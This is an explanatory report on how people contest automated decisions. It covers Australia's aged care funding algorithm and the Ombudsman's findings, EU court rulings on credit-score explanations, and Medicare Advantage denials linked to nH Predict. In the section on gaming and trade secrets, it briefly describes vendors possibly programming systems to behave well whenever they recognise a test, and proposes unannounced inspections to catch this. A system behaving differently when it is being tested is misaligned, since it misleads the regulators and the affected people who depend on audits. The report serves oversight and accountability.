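Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the IAT, has said she felt "fury" at what became of it. HelloCare (2026) reports that she saw the finished system as a betrayal of the group's intentions. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt because clinical assessors cannot override the algorithm's result even when they disagree with it.

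Families have complained about both outputs. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* mentions media reports of older people whose funding fell on reassessment although their needs had grown. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, heard from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. She faced a wait of ten to eleven months, according to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). For someone whose condition is getting worse quickly, the assessment could be out of date before help arrives. These individual reports cannot show how common such cases are.

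A Hindustan Times article makes a more technical objection. Ideally, developers would assess many people, record the services they then receive, and check whether those services led to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. The formula therefore aims to match expert opinion, which may be a reasonable stand-in for need but could differ from it, as health costs did in the earlier hospital example.

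The article also argues that the 11 tests each have an error rate and that the errors compound. They don't necessarily compound, since an overestimate on one test can offset an underestimate on another. Its claim that the tool may underestimate cognitive needs has some support in Taylor Fry's review. During the first half of the 2023 trial, very few assessments included the tests of cognition, and the department had to remind assessors to use them. Later assessments may have made up for this gap.

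### What the review figures show

An applicant who disagrees with a classification has 28 days to ask the department for an internal review. Separately, a delegate who finds a mistake in an assessment has 42 days to request a correction.

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 review requests since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. Over seven months, that is about ten times the old monthly rate. *Aged care assessments from humans not AI*, by the opposition MP David Batt, counts the 989 over five months, which would make it 14 times. Either way, few people request a review, since the 170 requests were fewer than one per thousand assessments in 2024–25, and ten times that rate is still below one in a hundred.

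The increase in requests doesn't prove that the algorithm makes more mistakes than the assessors did. The new system received a lot of publicity, and not every request concerns a funding level. The ban on overrides would also have produced more requests by itself, because disagreements that an assessor could once have settled during the assessment now go to a review officer.

Liao gives the results for the 606 requests that the department had finalised:

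| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not in any published category | 65 |
| **Total finalised** | **606** |

Reviewers decided 224 cases on the merits and changed 132 of them, an overturn rate of 59 per cent. The published categories add up to 541, which is 65 short of the total finalised. If all 65 were affirmed decisions, the overturn rate would be 46 per cent, and if all were changes, it would be 68 per cent. Reviewers changed 22 per cent of all finalised decisions, up from 13 per cent (24 of 181) at the time of the April hearing, as they got through more of the backlog.

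The 215 withdrawals are hard to interpret. Some people may have withdrawn because a new assessment solved the problem, or because they learned that a review could not give them what they wanted. Others may have given up, died or moved into residential care. If section 81-10 binds reviewers as it binds delegates, a reviewer can correct a wrong answer on the form or a misapplied rule but cannot replace a level because it is clinically wrong. In that case, most of the 132 changes come from errors in the data. An applicant whose level was too low despite accurate answers would be among the 92 affirmed, and the department would count that decision as correct in its statistics.

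### The Ombudsman's report

The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, opened an investigation in April 2026. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, warned in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that an inquiry into complaints could miss the main problem, the algorithm itself. The Ombudsman's report, published on 26 October, goes well beyond individual complaints. It finds that the department administered the assessment system unreasonably and makes ten recommendations. However, it did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right or establish how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that many results were inappropriate, but that can't be based on a measured rate.

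Anderson found that the trials and consultations the department had publicly relied on involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises The Guardian's account of the report, adds that government information had given the impression that this work covered the current model. Anderson also found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. These failures weaken the department's defence of the IAT, which depends on skilled assessors entering good answers.

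Anderson called the IAT a "technological black box" and found that the department had not followed two of the Robodebt Royal Commission's recommendations on automated decisions. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was not a black box model and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions are fair. Unlike a large learned model, a fixed formula is not inherently hard to understand, but outsiders could not examine this one because the Rules contain only the first two layers and not the regression equations in the third.

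On 6 October 2026 the department released details of the classification algorithm. According to EconoTimes, Anderson welcomed the release but was unsure whether the details were full enough for an independent specialist to recalculate a person's level. If they are, an applicant's family or advocate could work out which answer had lowered the applicant's level and check that answer, without the paired tests that a learned model requires.

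The report also criticises the department for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. Review requests could have warned it of problems, and so could attempted overrides, because the override button remained in the software and still prompted assessors for a reason. The department's papers from October 2025 say that it would monitor use of the button and work with assessment organisations to manage any use that broke the new guidance. This treats an attempted override as a breach to correct, but it also shows that a trained assessor who has just met the applicant thinks the result looks wrong. The department could have refused every override and still collected the reasons, sorted by diagnosis. At the April hearing, its officials could not say how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

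Anderson's main recommendation is a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He cannot enforce it. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) explains that he can make recommendations and ask an agency how it intends to act on them. The department "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

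### Exceptions, a bill and two more inquiries

The government had already begun to make exceptions. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the IAT had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. This correction covers only one diagnosis. In July the government announced an escalation process for assessors to refer doubtful results to the department. According to Liao, assessors can change the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the process "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail on appeals, while Anderson doubted that it would be enough. A further review route, for exceptional circumstances, should open in January 2027.

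Referring exceptions to the department keeps decisions consistent, because a small central team can apply one standard to all of them, but the team's capacity is limited. If assessors disagreed with the result in 5 per cent of 200,000 assessments a year and referred every such case, the department would receive 10,000 cases a year. It finalised 606 reviews in the first seven months, a pace of about 1,000 a year. The department would need many more reviewers, or most of those cases would have to fall outside its definition of exceptional.

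The opposition's alternative is a bill from its health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, that would let qualified assessors vary the result on the spot. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believe the algorithm's result was wrong. The Senate passed the bill, but it has not become law. The Nationals say only Labor, the governing party, voted against it. In November 2026 a Senate committee made 19 recommendations on Support at Home, including that the law be changed immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight* reports that the committee found the new mechanism for complex cases too inflexible at that stage.

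Neither side has published the evidence that would settle the argument. Assessors' overrides might add more errors than they remove, as most judges' overrides did in the bail study. The department could test this at modest cost by having assessors record a level for a few thousand applicants before seeing the algorithm's. A second assessor who knew neither result would then assess each applicant. The comparison would show how often assessors agree with each other, which concerns the department, and how often the algorithm differs from a level that two assessors reached independently, which concerns families.

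The government has commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, and expects to publish the review and table it in Parliament in the first half of 2027. The Senate committee has extended its inquiry until November 2027.

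## Credit scores in Europe: the right to an explanation and to contest a decision

An older Australian who thinks her funding level is wrong knows which department to ask for a review, but a customer turned down by a bank or phone company may not know that a score was the reason, or that it came from a company she has never dealt with. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights to find this out and to object, and two court cases about credit scores have settled much of what those rights mean.

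### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It applies to both fixed rules and learned models. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision.

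Article 15 lets anyone ask a company for a copy of the data it holds about them. A company that makes Article 22 decisions must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require it to supply that information even without a request.

These extra rights depend on whether someone has made an Article 22 decision and who made it. Credit agencies could argue that they had no such obligations because they only calculate scores and their clients make the decisions.

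### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, estimates how likely people are to repay a loan. It groups each person with others who have similar characteristics and assumes they will behave alike, so its scoring is a kind of learned system. After SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known in court as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for her data and told it to erase entries that she said were wrong.

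SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. When the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, whether calculating a score is already an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on the score.

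In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. The score also significantly affected applicants, since the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the score is too low.

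The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank might have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates scores, so OQ would not get the explanation she had a right to.

As a result, Article 22 prohibits this kind of scoring unless one of the exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German law authorised it. The court had serious doubts because the German statute regulates the use of scores, not their calculation.

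Whether the ruling covers a credit score depends on how lenders use it. Suppose one bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below a cut-off, while another reads such applicants' payslips and lends to 40 of every 100. The score probably determines the outcome at the first bank but not at the second. An applicant would need these figures to know whether the credit agency owes her an explanation, and only the banks have them.

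### A refused phone contract

In the case behind the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The agency went to court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019. It had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

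That ruling was final, but the agency told CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, and CK took the city to another court. An expert appointed by that court thought the agency should disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the agency had applied the same formula to other people.

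CK had good reason to check, because the score the agency sent her showed very good credit, while the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. Like a recruiter reading a language model's justification, she had been given reasons that might not be the reasons for the refusal.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what explanation the agency owed. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that an affected person can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must enable her to understand the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and the company must explain its system even if it is complicated. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be acceptable.

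The judges did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. They treated checking the accuracy of the data as a separate matter, covered by the ordinary right to a copy of one's data. If the agency had never given CK the assessment behind the refusal, she was entitled to it and to an explanation of why it differed from the score she had received.

A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court rather than simply withhold it. The authority or court weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

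The CJEU's press summary of the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), notes that the Court does not decide the dispute itself. The case went back to the court in Vienna more than five years after CK had first won.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision if an organisation based it on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud.

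Article 86 of the AI Act mainly adds coverage of decisions that a human makes with a system's help. The second bank in the SCHUFA example, whose staff read payslips, would have to explain how it used the score. But Article 86 does not give people a right to contest the decision, and the AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. For those, the GDPR is still the main protection.

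The EU AI Act's rules for the listed high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The National Law Review confirms that this includes credit assessment, where the previous date was 2 August 2026. The EU made the change through a regulation dated 8 July 2026, which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

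It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed along with the duties on high-risk systems. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in its guide *Digital Omnibus AI* that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 stands and that the amendment postpones only some of the duties. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, which suggests that people can already use it. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, so a bank could argue that it has no effect until the rules on those systems apply.

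### Staying outside Article 22

An organisation can avoid Article 22 by giving a human a real part in the decision. AMAS, a system developed by Austria's public employment service, estimated unemployed people's chances of finding work from nine kinds of data, including age, gender, health and education, and sorted the people into three groups. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, people in the lowest group could use 90 to 95 per cent of the support on offer but not the expensive specialised training. The data protection authority banned AMAS in 2020.

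The Federal Administrative Court overturned the ban on 1 September 2025, ruling that AMAS did not make Article 22 decisions. It distinguished the system from SCHUFA's because employment advisers interviewed each person first and could, and sometimes had to, change the result. They could also see an explanation of the classification and ask a colleague to check it. The software could not overwrite their corrections. Managers tracked how often advisers made changes, and each office had an ombudsman for complaints.

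These safeguards are better than those Australian aged care assessors have, but their existence does not show that advisers used them. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt a system's recommendations, which fits the experiments on human reviewers. The judges saw no indication that the advisers would do so, given their instructions and the controls. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Wiesbaden court had a finding about what banks did with low scores. The equivalent evidence for AMAS would be the share of classifications that advisers changed, which managers were supposed to track.

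The UK kept the GDPR in its own law when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general ban on solely automated decisions with general permission, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. A British lender can therefore rely on its own legitimate interests instead of showing that it needs automation for a contract. The SCHUFA judgment also doesn't bind British courts, as it came after the UK had left.

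A lender must still tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and have a human intervene. This leaves more to the affected person, who has to know about these safeguards and use them. The organisation also has to set them up. Many employers in the Information Commissioner's recruitment inquiry had not done so because they wrongly thought a human was making the decisions.

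### One sentence, three different refusals

The CJEU suggested telling people how different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, for example "with €200 more income you would have been accepted". A program can find such explanations by trying out changes to the inputs, so nobody has to understand how the model works.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose debt repayments are more than 25 per cent of their monthly income. It has an applicant's income as €2,000 and her repayments as €550, which is 27.5 per cent. With €200 more income, her repayments would be exactly 25 per cent and the lender would accept her:

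$$\frac{550}{2000} = 27.5\%, \qquad \frac{550}{2200} = 25\%$$

If the figures and the rule are right, the explanation is useful. She can work more hours or pay off a small loan, since cutting her repayments by €50 would also be enough. But the lender may have made a mistake. Its file might still include a €150 instalment on a car loan that she has finished paying off. Or her job might pay 14 monthly salaries a year, as many in Austria do, while the lender's program counts only 12.

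| What went wrong | True monthly income | True repayments | True share | Explanation she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €2,000 | €550 | 27.5% | "€200 more income" |
| Old car loan in the file | €2,000 | €400 | 20% | "€200 more income" |
| Two salaries left out | €2,333 | €550 | 23.6% | "€200 more income" |

She should have got the loan in the last two cases, but the explanation is the same in all three. It is also true in all three, because the program would have accepted an income of €2,200.

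Huang and Grote point out that a different explanation might have exposed the mistake to their mortgage applicant. If the lender had written "with repayments of €500 or less", she would have realised that something was wrong, because she pays €400. They add that nothing ensures she will get the explanation she needs.

A copy of her data would also reveal the old car loan, so the two rights in the Dun & Bradstreet judgment work better together. The missing salaries are harder to spot, because the file would correctly show a monthly salary of €2,000 and she might never think to ask how the program turns it into an income.

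### Recourse and contestation

Philosophers and computer scientists use "recourse" to mean changing one's circumstances to get a better decision next time. Two papers in 2026 distinguished it from contestation. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, since the applicant accepts the decision and the lender helps her plan. Contestation concerns a past decision and is adversarial, because the lender may prefer that she doesn't find the error.

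Recourse and contesting a decision also require different information. Advice on recourse should mention things that a person can change, such as her savings. The most useful explanations for contesting a decision often involve things she cannot change, as in "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview", so one explanation is unlikely to serve both purposes. A wrongly refused applicant who receives only recourse advice may work extra hours to make up for the lender's mistake.

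A lender that chooses which explanation to send can choose one that doesn't reveal a problem. Sending every explanation is impractical. Huang and Grote note that a model might still reject a non-white woman if she were white, or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes to five such characteristics takes 31 tests, even if each has only two possible values.

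Freiesleben and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose an applicant with €2,200 gets a loan, an almost identical one with €2,150 does not, and people so similar ought to receive the same decision. Then one of the two decisions is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show whether it is the refusal or the acceptance.

The same applies to LIME, a common method that estimates how each input raises or lowers a model's output for cases like the applicant's. It might show that, oddly, asking for a larger loan improves her chances of approval. If she is right that it shouldn't, the model's probabilities are wrong somewhere near her case, but the refusal could still be correct.

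They argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify reversing a decision. One is evidence that the data were wrong, if the corrected figures would have changed the outcome, as with the old car loan. Another is relevant evidence that the system never considered, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. They show that, with ideal models, taking more evidence into account never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. Real lenders don't have a model for every document an applicant might send, so a person has to judge the rest, with the difficulties of human review.

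The last kind is disagreement between equally good models, or *predictive multiplicity*. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose the bank repeats the training 100 times and gets equally accurate models, of which 35 accept the applicant and 65 refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

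This is good evidence that the decision was close to arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that the bank should have accepted her. It also doesn't reveal flaws that the models share. All 100 would refuse her if they all used the wrong income or had learned the same bias from the same past cases.

### Letting people test the system

Several researchers therefore propose that affected people choose the changes themselves. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access and argue that the GDPR may already provide for it. Huang and Grote would give people a limited number of questions and help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. If someone with a mental illness fails a personality test, for example, the case worker could point out that the two may be connected, which the person may not realise.

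Stewart has the most detailed proposal. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her own case and see the scores, but not the model's workings. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests would cover characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability. If the scores differed enough between versions that should be equivalent, she would have grounds for an appeal, and the company would have to justify the difference.

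In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42 in a hiring system that requires 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71, and she passes. Changing her name instead raises it to 0.58, which is still too low. Unlike an auditor's paired tests, Maria's test shows that the date affected her own rejection. It does not prove discrimination, and the employer could still try to show that the difference was legitimate.

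The loan applicant could use the same access to enter repayments of €400 and see the lender accept her. She would first need to know that the file listed €550, so testing works best when she also has a copy of the data. Testing might also reveal the missing salaries, if she thought to try her yearly income divided by 12. Testing would help little if the model had the wrong goal, such as predicting who will leave the unemployment register, because the model could still respond sensibly to every change.

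Stewart's court cases weakly support the idea that evidence matters more than explanations. Four challengers received detailed explanations but no evidence about the system, and all four lost. Challengers who obtained evidence won about equally often whether their explanation was good, partial or missing. But four cases are very few, and the totals differ slightly between Stewart's tables.

### Gaming, trade secrets and cost

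People could use the tests to learn how to cheat, but Stewart argues that 50 tests would cover less than 1 per cent of the possible cases in a system with dozens of inputs. Stewart adds that American fair housing groups have sent in matched pairs of test applicants since 1968 without the gaming that critics predicted. For fraud detection, where cheating is the main danger, licensed representatives would run the tests on people's behalf.

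This reply is weaker for simple systems. An applicant can find the cut-off for one input by halving the range with each test, so she would need nine tests to locate an income threshold to within €10 in a range of about €5,000. She could work out the 25 per cent rule in an afternoon. However, a lender that checks payslips loses little if applicants know the rule. Huang and Grote are more concerned that well-off people can more easily adjust their details to suit a model, which could widen existing inequalities.

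A vendor might also cheat by programming its system to behave well whenever it recognises a test, as some carmakers did with emissions. Stewart suggests unannounced inspections with unusual test cases, and penalties for vendors whose systems treat tests differently from real applications.

Companies also object that test access would give away trade secrets. With enough answers, a competitor could reconstruct a model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Huang and Grote accept that preventing this requires limiting the number of questions, which makes it harder for people to find the evidence they need. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a court can help settle particular disputes by examining secret material without passing all of it on. But the judgment does not establish a right to run tests, and most people can't realistically go to court over a €10 phone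 contract.

The cost is hard to estimate. Stewart cites American credit reporting, where people file about 8 million disputes a year, equal to 4 per cent of consumers who use credit, with each dispute costing $5 to $10. Answering a GDPR request for data costs €15 to €50. If a lender refused 100,000 applications a year and 4 per cent of those applicants asked for a test costing €50, the tests would cost €200,000, or €2 per refusal. But the 4 per cent is a share of all credit users, and people who have just been turned down have more reason to ask. If 30 per cent asked, the tests would cost €1.5 million. Paying case workers and training extra models to measure disagreement would each add much more.

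Critics also object that a right to explanation holds models to a higher standard than people, because nobody can run 50 tests on a human loan officer. Stewart answers that a loan officer can be questioned in court, while a model repeats the same mistake in thousands of cases. Some critics would prefer independent bodies to certify models, much as regulators approve medicines. Certification would spare applicants the work, but a certificate for a model that is 95 per cent accurate does not help someone in the other 5 per cent. Abiri (2026) adds in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that accuracy alone does not make people accept a system's authority, and that they also want reasons they can follow and a credible review.

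Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that automating decisions may be questionable if an organisation cannot afford to let people contest them properly. Huang and Grote more cautiously leave open how much cost is tolerable. The answer probably depends on the decision. A mortgage refusal could easily justify an hour of a case worker's time, but for a €10 phone contract it would be cheaper for the operator to show the customer her data and have someone look again.

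## Medicare coverage denials in the United States: appeals that few people make

When an insurer refuses to pay for a nursing facility, older Americans or their doctors can ask it to reconsider. This takes much less evidence than Europeans need to contest a credit score. In June 2024, insurers reversed their decisions in 95 per cent of these appeals, but patients and doctors appealed fewer than one in five refusals.

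### Approval before treatment

Medicare covers Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals directly. More than half of beneficiaries have instead joined a Medicare Advantage plan, where a private insurer provides the benefits under contract with the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare.

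Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they won't pay for a treatment unless they approve it beforehand. They made nearly 53 million such decisions in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Insurers use prior authorisation to avoid paying for unnecessary care, which can be expensive. For example, a stay in a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy after leaving hospital, cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023.

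After approving an admission, the insurer reviews the patient's case again during the stay and stops paying once it decides that she no longer needs that level of care. The best statistics on denials cover admissions, but the best-known lawsuit is about stays that an insurer cut short.

### The inspector general's study

In June 2026 the Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) published a study of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities. According to PALTmed (2026), an association of clinicians who work in nursing homes, the study used June 2024 data on 19 insurers, which covered 29.3 million people, or about 86 per cent of Medicare Advantage enrolment.

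The Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of the prior authorization requests, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). Patients and their doctors or facilities appealed 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95 per cent of the appealed denials. In these appeals the insurer reviews its own decision. An independent body hears the case only if the insurer refuses again.

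Insurers' denial rates ranged from 0.4 to 23 per cent. They denied 40 per cent of requests for people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. According to LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage*, some insurers thought that these residents could return to their nursing home and have occasional skilled nursing there, or that some were too ill for daily therapy. LeadingAge, which represents care providers, suspects that the real reason is cost, since Medicare benefits pay for the entire skilled stay.

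Insurers often hire a contractor to process requests. One contractor, naviHealth, belongs to UnitedHealth Group but also works for other insurers. It handled half of the requests in the study and denied 14 per cent of them, and the insurers later overturned 97 per cent of its appealed denials. By these figures naviHealth issued about 700 of every 1,200 denials. If people appealed its denials as often as everyone else's, insurers must also have overturned about 92 per cent of the other appealed denials, so naviHealth's rate was not very unusual.

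### How many denials were wrong

The 95 per cent reversal rate applies only to denials that somebody appealed. Suppose doctors send in 10,000 requests. The insurers deny 1,200, and people appeal 216 of those but not the other 984. The insurers then reverse about 205 of the appealed denials and uphold 11.

If all 984 of those denials were right, then 205 of the 1,200 were wrong, or 17 per cent. If all 984 were wrong, the total is 1,189, or 99 per cent. More generally, let $a$ be the appeal rate, $r$ the overturn rate and $q$ the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. The share of all denials that were wrong is then

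$$a\,r + (1-a)\,q = 0.17 + 0.82\,q$$

Nobody has measured $q$. If $q$ is 25 per cent, about 38 per cent of all denials were wrong, and if it is 50 per cent, about 58 per cent were.

The inspector general's companion study covered admissions to two more expensive kinds of care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke, and long-term care hospitals treat patients with several serious conditions at once. On appeal, the insurers overturned 43 per cent of denials for the first and 36 per cent for the second, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. With the denial and appeal rates that KFF gives, the same calculation for 10,000 requests of each kind comes out as follows:

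| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 1,200 | 5,400 | 6,500 |
| Appealed | 216 | 1,674 | 2,340 |
| Reversed | 205 | 720 | 842 |
| Overturn rate | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Wrong denials, lowest share | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Wrong denials, highest share | 99% | 82% | 77% |

The nursing facility figure made the headlines, but the insurers reversed about four times as many denials per 10,000 requests for long-term care hospitals, because they had denied a much larger share of them. An overturn rate of 36 per cent therefore isn't reassuring. The minimum share of denials that were wrong is also about the same for all three, despite the large difference in overturn rates.

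### Who appeals, and with which documents

The unappealed denials were probably right more often than the appealed ones. Hospital staff with limited time would likely appeal the cases they expected to win. Some patients may also have gone home because they recovered faster than expected or preferred to be there.

But the people who give up may have cases just as strong. In *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver points out that patients with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal, and that relatives may have to learn the process during a family crisis. A woman with dementia and no family nearby needs a nursing facility as much as one whose daughter spends two afternoons on the phone to the insurer. If who appealed depended only on having such help, $q$ would be close to 95 per cent.

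By rereading a random sample of 400 unappealed denials, a reviewer could estimate $q$, the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, to within about 5 points. Setting aside doubts about the appealed cases, that would give the share of all denials that were wrong to within about 4 points. LeadingAge reports that the inspector general intends to review a sample of case files in depth. If that sample includes unappealed denials, the review could narrow the range of 17 to 99 per cent to a usable estimate.

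Even the 17 per cent at the bottom of the range holds only if every reversal corrected a mistake, which AHIP, the insurers' trade association, disputes. Its spokesman, Chris Bond, complained that the inspector general did not report the reasons for the denials and so could not separate administrative refusals, such as those for missing documents or an out-of-network provider, from refusals on medical grounds. AHIP says insurers often reverse a denial because the provider has sent information missing from the original request.

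Such a denial can be the wrong outcome for the patient even if the reviewer didn't misjudge the file. For example, a hospital's request might leave out the physiotherapist's notes, which show that the patient can't stand without two helpers. She needed the nursing facility and still spends the extra days in hospital, but the reviewer may have judged the incomplete file correctly. If half of the 205 reversals were like this, the reviewer misjudgements known from appeals would make up only about 9 per cent of all denials.

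AHIP's explanation is plausible for many cases, but it doesn't easily account for the differences between kinds of care. Hospitals presumably leave documents out of requests for rehabilitation facilities too, yet insurers overturned only 43 per cent of those denials. For the explanation to hold, missing paperwork would have to be much more common, or matter much more, in requests for nursing facilities.

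KFF suggests another reason for the 95 per cent. Being overruled by an independent reviewer lowers a plan's star ratings, the public quality scores that CMS gives to Medicare plans, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant them all. UnitedHealth overturned 99.7 per cent of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When an insurer reverses nearly every appealed denial, the reversals don't show which denials were wrong.

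Conceding appeals would also cost insurers little, because 995 of the 1,200 denials stand. At traditional Medicare's average of $16,000 a stay, those denials save the insurers about $16 million in nursing facility care, although they may spend some of that on care at home. This doesn't prove that any insurer denies care to profit from people who don't appeal, but appeals would do little to discourage an insurer from doing so.

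Winning an appeal does not undo all of the harm. LeadingAge reports that decisions took six days on average, and that 17 per cent of people waited ten days or more, usually in a hospital bed. The inspector general, quoted in Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, warned that longer waits for rehabilitation after a brain injury are associated with less recovery, and that extra days in hospital raise the risk of infections and falls.

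Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal, so that a regulator could tell a billing code error from a misjudgment about the patient. The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the contractor involved, and to address problems in the first review. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed. It has begun a pilot to collect more detailed data and expects to require them from 2027, but KFF thinks the data won't be available for several years.

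### nH Predict and the lawsuit over shortened stays

Press coverage often connects the 97 per cent to nH Predict, software that naviHealth uses to estimate how long a patient will need rehabilitation. The inspector general's study counted denials of admission and appeals against them, and did not test any algorithm. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth's staff stopped using nH Predict for any part of admission reviews in May 2023, a year before the month studied. It also says naviHealth has never used the tool for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, where naviHealth's denial rates were 68 and 73 per cent. If that is right, something other than nH Predict explains those denials.

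The dispute over nH Predict is about coverage after admission. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate is the lead plaintiff in *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which patients and their families filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The plaintiffs want to represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict.

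nH Predict is a learned system. It compares a new patient with a database of about six million earlier ones and estimates, among other things, how many days she will spend in the facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to end coverage. They also allege that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed, and that the company knew this. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

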